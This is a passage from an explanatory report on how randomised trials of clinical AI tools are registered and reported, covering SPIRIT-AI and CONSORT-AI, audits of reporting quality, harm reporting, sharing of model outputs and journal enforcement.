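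The analysis plan is especially important when researchers randomise clinicians. The Kenyan trial's raw and adjusted results pointed in opposite directions, so readers must be able to check that the researchers chose the adjusted analysis before they saw either result.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules most leading medical journals follow, requires registration before the first patient enrols. American law is looser, giving sponsors of most controlled trials of FDA-regulated devices until 21 days after the first patient enrols to register, and normally a year after collecting the last data on the main outcome to post results. Small feasibility studies are exempt, and the law does not cover software that isn't a device. ClinicalTrials.gov normally hides the entry for a device trial until the FDA authorises the device, unless the sponsor agrees to publish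 the entry. A hospital could therefore register its sepsis trial as the law requires, yet the public could not see that the trial existed.

Registered trials often have no public results. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) found 62 completed AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2019, of which seven had published results. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 devices already on the American market to a registered trial. Twelve devices had results in the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication.

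These figures probably make the record look worse than it is. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registrations through links in the FDA's public summaries, so they would have missed any trial not linked there. They also do not report how many of the 34 trials had finished. However, they describe the trials as prospective, while their table classes four as retrospective.

### A guideline for each stage

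Reporting guidelines are checklists of what a paper or protocol should contain. Three of them cover successive stages of testing clinical AI on patients.

DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small live studies, such as the Boston study of Google's AMIE. Researchers should report the system's errors and malfunctions, how easily people could use it, and whether users got better with practice. They should also report every change to the system, including when and why it was made and any effect on the results. The switch to a faster language model halfway through the AMIE study is one such change.

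SPIRIT-AI is a checklist for the protocol of a larger trial, and CONSORT-AI is for the report of its results. They add items to SPIRIT and CONSORT, the general checklists for trial protocols and reports. The same international group wrote both AI versions and published them on the same day, SPIRIT-AI in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and CONSORT-AI in a paper by Liu and colleagues (2020). In the first survey, 103 people rated the possible items. A meeting of 31 people then voted, and an item needed 80% support to be included. The final versions had 15 items for SPIRIT-AI and 14 for CONSORT-AI.

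For an unvalidated model, these matter most:

- **Version.** The paper should identify the version of the algorithm that patients' clinicians used.
- **Input data.** It should explain which data the model could accept, how the researchers obtained them, and what happened when they were poor or missing. The file format that broke the Toronto kidney model belongs here.
- **The user's role.** It should describe who handled the inputs, what expertise they needed, and how the output contributed to decisions about care.
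- **Performance errors.** It should explain how the researchers looked for the model's errors and what they found. Liu and colleagues define an error broadly, as any case in which the software fails to perform as expected, and let the researchers decide what to count.
- **Access.** It should state whether and how other people can get the software or its code.

The last two items are weak, because a team that never analysed errors can comply by explaining why, and a company can meet the access item by stating that its code is secret.

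SPIRIT-AI also has an item for existing evidence about the model, which is the natural place to report a silent trial. CONSORT-AI has no item for the model's training data, although readers would need to know about the data to judge whether a result might apply elsewhere.

### The 2025 revisions left the AI versions behind

Both AI checklists extend older documents that have since changed. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 2010 edition on which CONSORT-AI is built. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the changes, the new CONSORT has 30 items and the new SPIRIT has 34. Both have a section on open science and give more attention to harms. A summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, also titled *CONSORT 2025 statement*, lists new CONSORT items on data sharing, conflicts of interest, patient involvement, missing data, how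 researchers assessed harms, and how they delivered the intervention.

The new edition fills some gaps that mattered for AI trials. For example, researchers should now report who was eligible to provide the care being tested, which is useful when a model's effect depends on how experienced its users are.

EURETINA's notice for eye specialists, *new consort 2025 statement has announced an expanded checklist*, quotes the instruction that the 2010 version "should no longer be used". No updated SPIRIT-AI or CONSORT-AI seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A team reporting a trial now has to combine the 2025 checklist with the 14 CONSORT-AI items, which are numbered to match the 2010 checklist. This is a nuisance but shouldn't stop anyone, because the AI items still make sense on their own.

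Authors can choose from many other checklists. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) found 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting clinical AI, few of them validated. One of the newest checklists is *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), which covers medical studies of language models generally, not only trials. A new checklist would probably be less useful than an update to the ones trial teams already know.

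### What audits have found

Several audits have compared published trials with CONSORT-AI. The table below shows the share of reports that met each item in three of them. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 trials of many kinds. It is the oldest of the three and is now mainly of historical interest. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) covers 19 trials and 21 protocols. An audit by Ko and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers 74 reports of generative AI trials.

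| Item | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials | Zhong and colleagues, 19 trials | Ko and colleagues, 74 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Which input data were acceptable | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| Handling of poor or missing input | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Users' part in handling input | 97% | 79% | 34% |
| How the output contributed to care | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
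| Access to the software or code | 42% | 16% | 42% |

The two reviews scored reporting differently, so their results do not show that it got worse between 2024 and 2026. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. Ko and colleagues split each item into questions and counted it as met only if the report answered all of them. When they gave partial credit, the score for reporting the users' part in handling input rose from 34% to 69%, but the score for reporting on poor or missing input rose only to 5%.

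Ko and colleagues argue that the item on poor input suits scans and blood tests better than chatbots, whose input people type during the trial. That explains some of the omissions, but the item could still be useful. For example, if a clinician typed only two words into a patient's record, a reader would want to know whether a tool like Penda's gives advice, gives no advice or prompts for more detail. A report should also explain how the team kept patients' names out of systems that were not allowed to receive them. Eight reports covered such matters in part, and none covered them fully.

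A version number is not enough to identify a language model, because "GPT-4" has referred to several versions and the same version can behave differently with different instructions or settings. In a simulation that Ko and colleagues cite, GPT-4o's leading diagnosis in four emergency cases was right every time at the setting that gives the least varied answers, but only 89% of the time at a more variable one. CONSORT-AI covers neither the standing instructions nor such settings, and only 20 of the 74 reports gave the instructions. Ko and colleagues want a new extension that covers both, along with the date of use and whether the researchers accessed the model through a website or a direct connection.

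All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only six of the 38 reports on tools for patients and other laypeople did. Someone using a chatbot alone has no clinician to catch its mistakes, so readers need to know what the researchers told participants about interpreting its answers.

Some of these gaps begin in the trial protocol. Of the 21 protocols that Zhong and colleagues examined, only five had a plan for finding and analysing errors or explained why there was none, and only two explained how the team would deal with poor input. This information is much harder to collect later.

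None of the three audits gives a clear count of how many trials reported harm to patients. An analysis of a model's errors does not show whether patients were harmed, because an error can be harmless and a correct alert can distract a doctor from something more urgent. Medical trials in general have a poor record of reporting harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007 in leading general medical journals, of which 89% mentioned adverse events but 27% gave no information on severe ones.

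### Three ways a report can mislead

A trial that finds no significant difference in harm may have been too small to detect one. The Kenyan trial's abstract calls the tool's assistance safe, although its data were compatible with nearly twice the odds of death or hospital admission. To support a claim of safety, researchers have to decide beforehand how large an increase in harm they need to rule out, then enrol enough patients to do so. For example, if 3.5 patients per 1,000 die or go into hospital with usual care, a trial would need about 36,000 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 50% rise, assuming the tool makes no difference. That is nearly four times the size of the Kenyan trial, and it doesn't include the extra patients needed because of clustering.

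Harm in one group can also disappear from a summary. In the Yale trial, the overall death rates did not reveal the excess deaths at two hospitals. The Yale researchers rightly put the finding in their abstract, but later readers can still miss it because reviews often sort trials by their main result, and the Yale trial would count as one with no effect. Many trials do not produce the figures needed to detect such harm. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, only nine reported any subgroup analysis, and only three did so by race or ethnicity.

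Subgroup results need careful wording because some will look alarming by chance. The abstract should give the numbers and state whether the researchers planned the comparison in advance.

A hospital that calls a deployment quality improvement may never publish the results. The results of Penda's first study are public because Penda and OpenAI chose to publish them. Another provider could run the same randomised comparison, find that patients did worse, switch the tool off and tell nobody. Three of the randomised trials in Ko and colleagues' audit followed SQUIRE, the reporting guideline for quality improvement, which has no item for registration. A hospital that assigns a tool at random should register the comparison, whatever it calls the project, because other hospitals need to know about failures too.

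### What harm listings and shared outputs add

Once a device is on the market, hospitals and manufacturers can report harms to regulators, but nobody knows how many patients the reports represent. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports about machine-learning devices described actual harm. That percentage doesn't measure how often the devices hurt people. A trial has a known number of patients in each arm, so its rate of serious events can be calculated and compared between arms.

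A list of the events in each arm, like the one from the Kenyan trial, is more useful than a statement that no event was related to the software, because readers can see what happened without relying on the researchers' judgement about the cause. Reviewers can also combine events from several trials, which may be the only practical way to study rare harms before a tool is in wide use. This works only if the trials define and collect events in similar ways.

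The standard categories of serious adverse events may miss harms caused by a chatbot. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a protocol for a trial with surgical patients, lists some more likely harms in advance, including misunderstood information, anxiety and delay in seeing a doctor. The researchers will record these alongside the usual adverse events, and may suspend parts of the system if they suspect it caused any of them.

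If researchers also share the model's outputs, others can look for mistakes the researchers missed. With the full set of outputs from Kenya, for example, an outside team could look for cases in which the tool wrongly raised no concern. The team could also run the stored inputs through a newer model to see how often the advice changes, which would help a hospital decide whether the old result still applies.

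Clinicians' notes can identify patients, so researchers can protect privacy by letting approved outsiders analyse the notes on a secure computer without taking copies. They can usually publish the tool's standing instructions, the marking scheme and the reviewers' grades with much less risk.

### Stricter guidelines from outside medicine

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which came out in May, contains 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. It goes further than the medical checklists in several ways. Researchers should:

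- look for harms in the same way in both arms, and report all of them by arm in the main results, whether or not the difference is significant
- list the ways the tool might fail before they collect any data
- share the prompts, materials, data and analysis code
- disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its model
- treat a claim of a new effect as well supported only if P is below 0.005.

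It also ranks studies by how far outsiders have checked them. At the lowest level, researchers only disclose what they did. At higher levels, an independent person confirms that the shared files are complete and that the code produces the published results, and other teams then test whether the findings hold up. These checks are worthwhile because, according to research it cites on economics and political science, about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing contain non-trivial coding errors.

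The guidelines include a template for stating a result, and a statement in that form should not call the tool "safe". For the Kenyan trial, it would read something like this: among consenting primary care patients in Nairobi, giving clinicians the tool multiplied the odds of treatment failure within 14 days by 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

Medical researchers should borrow the rules on harms and sharing before the one on P values. Lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 would require about 70% more patients for the same chance of detecting an effect, and clinical trials are already expensive. The lower threshold would also be a bad rule for harm, because the excess deaths at the two Yale hospitals missed it after adjustment, and that would not have justified leaving them unreported.

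The framework paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research. It also says that CONSORT-AI includes items on training data and update policies, but these are not in the CONSORT-AI checklist. A team relying on the paper's summary could therefore think the medical standard covers more than it does.

### What journals and funders enforce

In May 2023, Martindale and colleagues checked the policies of the 52 journals that had published the trials in their audit. Two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. There seems to be no newer count. Authors still rarely mention CONSORT-AI. Only nine of the 74 reports in Ko and colleagues' audit cited it.

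Those nine met 64% of the items that applied to them, compared with 47% for the rest. Ko and colleagues conclude that enforcing the checklist would fix some of the gaps. It might, but researchers who choose to follow a checklist are probably more careful anyway, and even those nine left out about a third of the applicable items.

Journals that follow the editors' committee also require a data-sharing statement, but authors can state that they will not share anything. The US National Institutes of Health requires researchers to register every clinical trial it funds and post the results, including trials of software that device law does not cover. A company that tests such software with its own money has no such obligation.

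Journals and registries usually discover omissions too late to correct them. An ethics committee sees the protocol before any patient enrols, so it could refuse approval until the trial is publicly registered and the protocol names the model version and explains how the team plans to look for errors.
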